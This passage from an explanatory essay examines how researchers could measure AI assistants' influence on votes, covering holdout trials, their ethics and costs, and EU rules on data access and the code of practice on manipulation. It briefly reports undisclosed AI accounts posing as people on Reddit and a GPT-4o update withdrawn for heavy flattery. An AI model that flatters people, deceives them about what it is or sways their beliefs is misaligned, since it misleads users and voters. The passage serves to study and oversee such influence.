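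The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit was worse because its undisclosed AI accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. After the moderators complained, the researchers said they would not publish their results.

A holdout differs from both, as long as the company tests only versions it is prepared to give everyone. Each user then gets a model they could have received anyway, and the lottery decides only who gets it first. If the new version sways votes, a trial limits the damage to half the towns, while an ordinary release affects all of them and leaves no comparison group for detecting the effect. A trial of a deliberately slanted model, like the one in the UBI study, would need each participant's explicit agreement.

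That defence is incomplete because people in the towns haven't agreed to take part in research about their votes, and those who don't use the assistant have no setting to switch off. The company could announce the trial publicly, let users opt out and have an independent ethics board approve the plan. But a prominent notice would change what the trial measures, since a short warning noticeably weakened persuasion in the experiments described earlier.

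A more troubling objection is that a company that can measure how its models shift votes could use the same method to increase the shift. This is harder if a third party holds the survey answers. But a company with that aim could already run trials in secret, and outsiders would have no results to compare with its public statements.

Companies already compare model versions on their users for other purposes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily. OpenAI later explained that small tests on live users had suggested that people liked the update. The tests measured whether users were pleased, and as far as OpenAI has reported, nobody checked whether the model had changed what they believed.

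### Commercial secrets

To check a trial, outsiders would need the assignments, the dates, the tags and the tagging rule, but not the model, its training data or its hidden instructions. The published report could call the versions A and B. Advertising research already protects confidential details this way. Johnson and colleagues signed a confidentiality agreement and call their retailer "Sportsing Inc."

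The time and money required are a more serious obstacle. The same team spent three years building the ghost-ad system at Google, and had to keep updating it as the advertising platform changed. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers only analysed existing conversations, but the company still found it slow and resource-intensive. Running two models on every message would also be expensive, although a company could do so only for messages on the subject under study, which would be rare.

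Companies probably have more to fear from the result. If a company found that its assistant had shifted an election by a percentage point, its critics could use that evidence against it, and perhaps a court could too. A voluntary scheme would therefore tend to attract companies that expect reassuring results.

### What European law gives researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act is the main law that could open such data to outsiders. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population use each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

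*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can get data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. They can ask a company directly for data that is already publicly accessible. For internal data, they must first pass a vetting process, and their research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include effects on elections and public debate.

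The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Researchers can request, for example, data on individual people's exposure to content and the results of A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons of product versions. Commercial considerations can lead to tighter security, such as analysis on a system that the data never leaves, but they are not automatically grounds for refusal. Applicants must disclose their funding, show that they are independent of commercial interests and give a legal basis for handling personal data. European law gives extra protection to data on political opinions.

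None of this requires a company to run a trial. A company can also answer a request by showing that the data do not exist, as it could if it had never asked users about their opinions. Researchers might get round this by requesting records of which users saw which version in an ordinary A/B test, and combining them with their own survey of users who agree to take part. The regulation provides for combining company data with other sources, but nobody seems to have tried this with an assistant.

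It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but much of ChatGPT's use involves no web search. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service, which suggests that it could also treat ChatGPT's search and chat functions differently. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If Ruth lived in the EU and ChatGPT answered her without searching the web, researchers might not have a right to data about her conversation.

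As of mid-October, the Commission had designated no other chatbot. Outsiders can more easily request data on Google's AI Overviews, which are part of a search engine that the Commission designated earlier. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch describes its request for data on whether the Overviews divert readers from news sites.

Access has been slow. The vetting process opened in October 2025, and by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had yet obtained data, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how a regulator rejected their application and what they think later applicants should know.

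The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with influence more directly. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks that makers of the most capable models should always assess, alongside mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It describes this risk as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

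A small, unintended slant might not count as strategic, even if it reached millions of voters. The code also leaves companies a wide choice of tests, including standard benchmarks, attempts to make a model misbehave and studies with human participants. A company could comply by testing in a laboratory how persuasive its model is, without surveying the people who use its assistant or the people they talk to.
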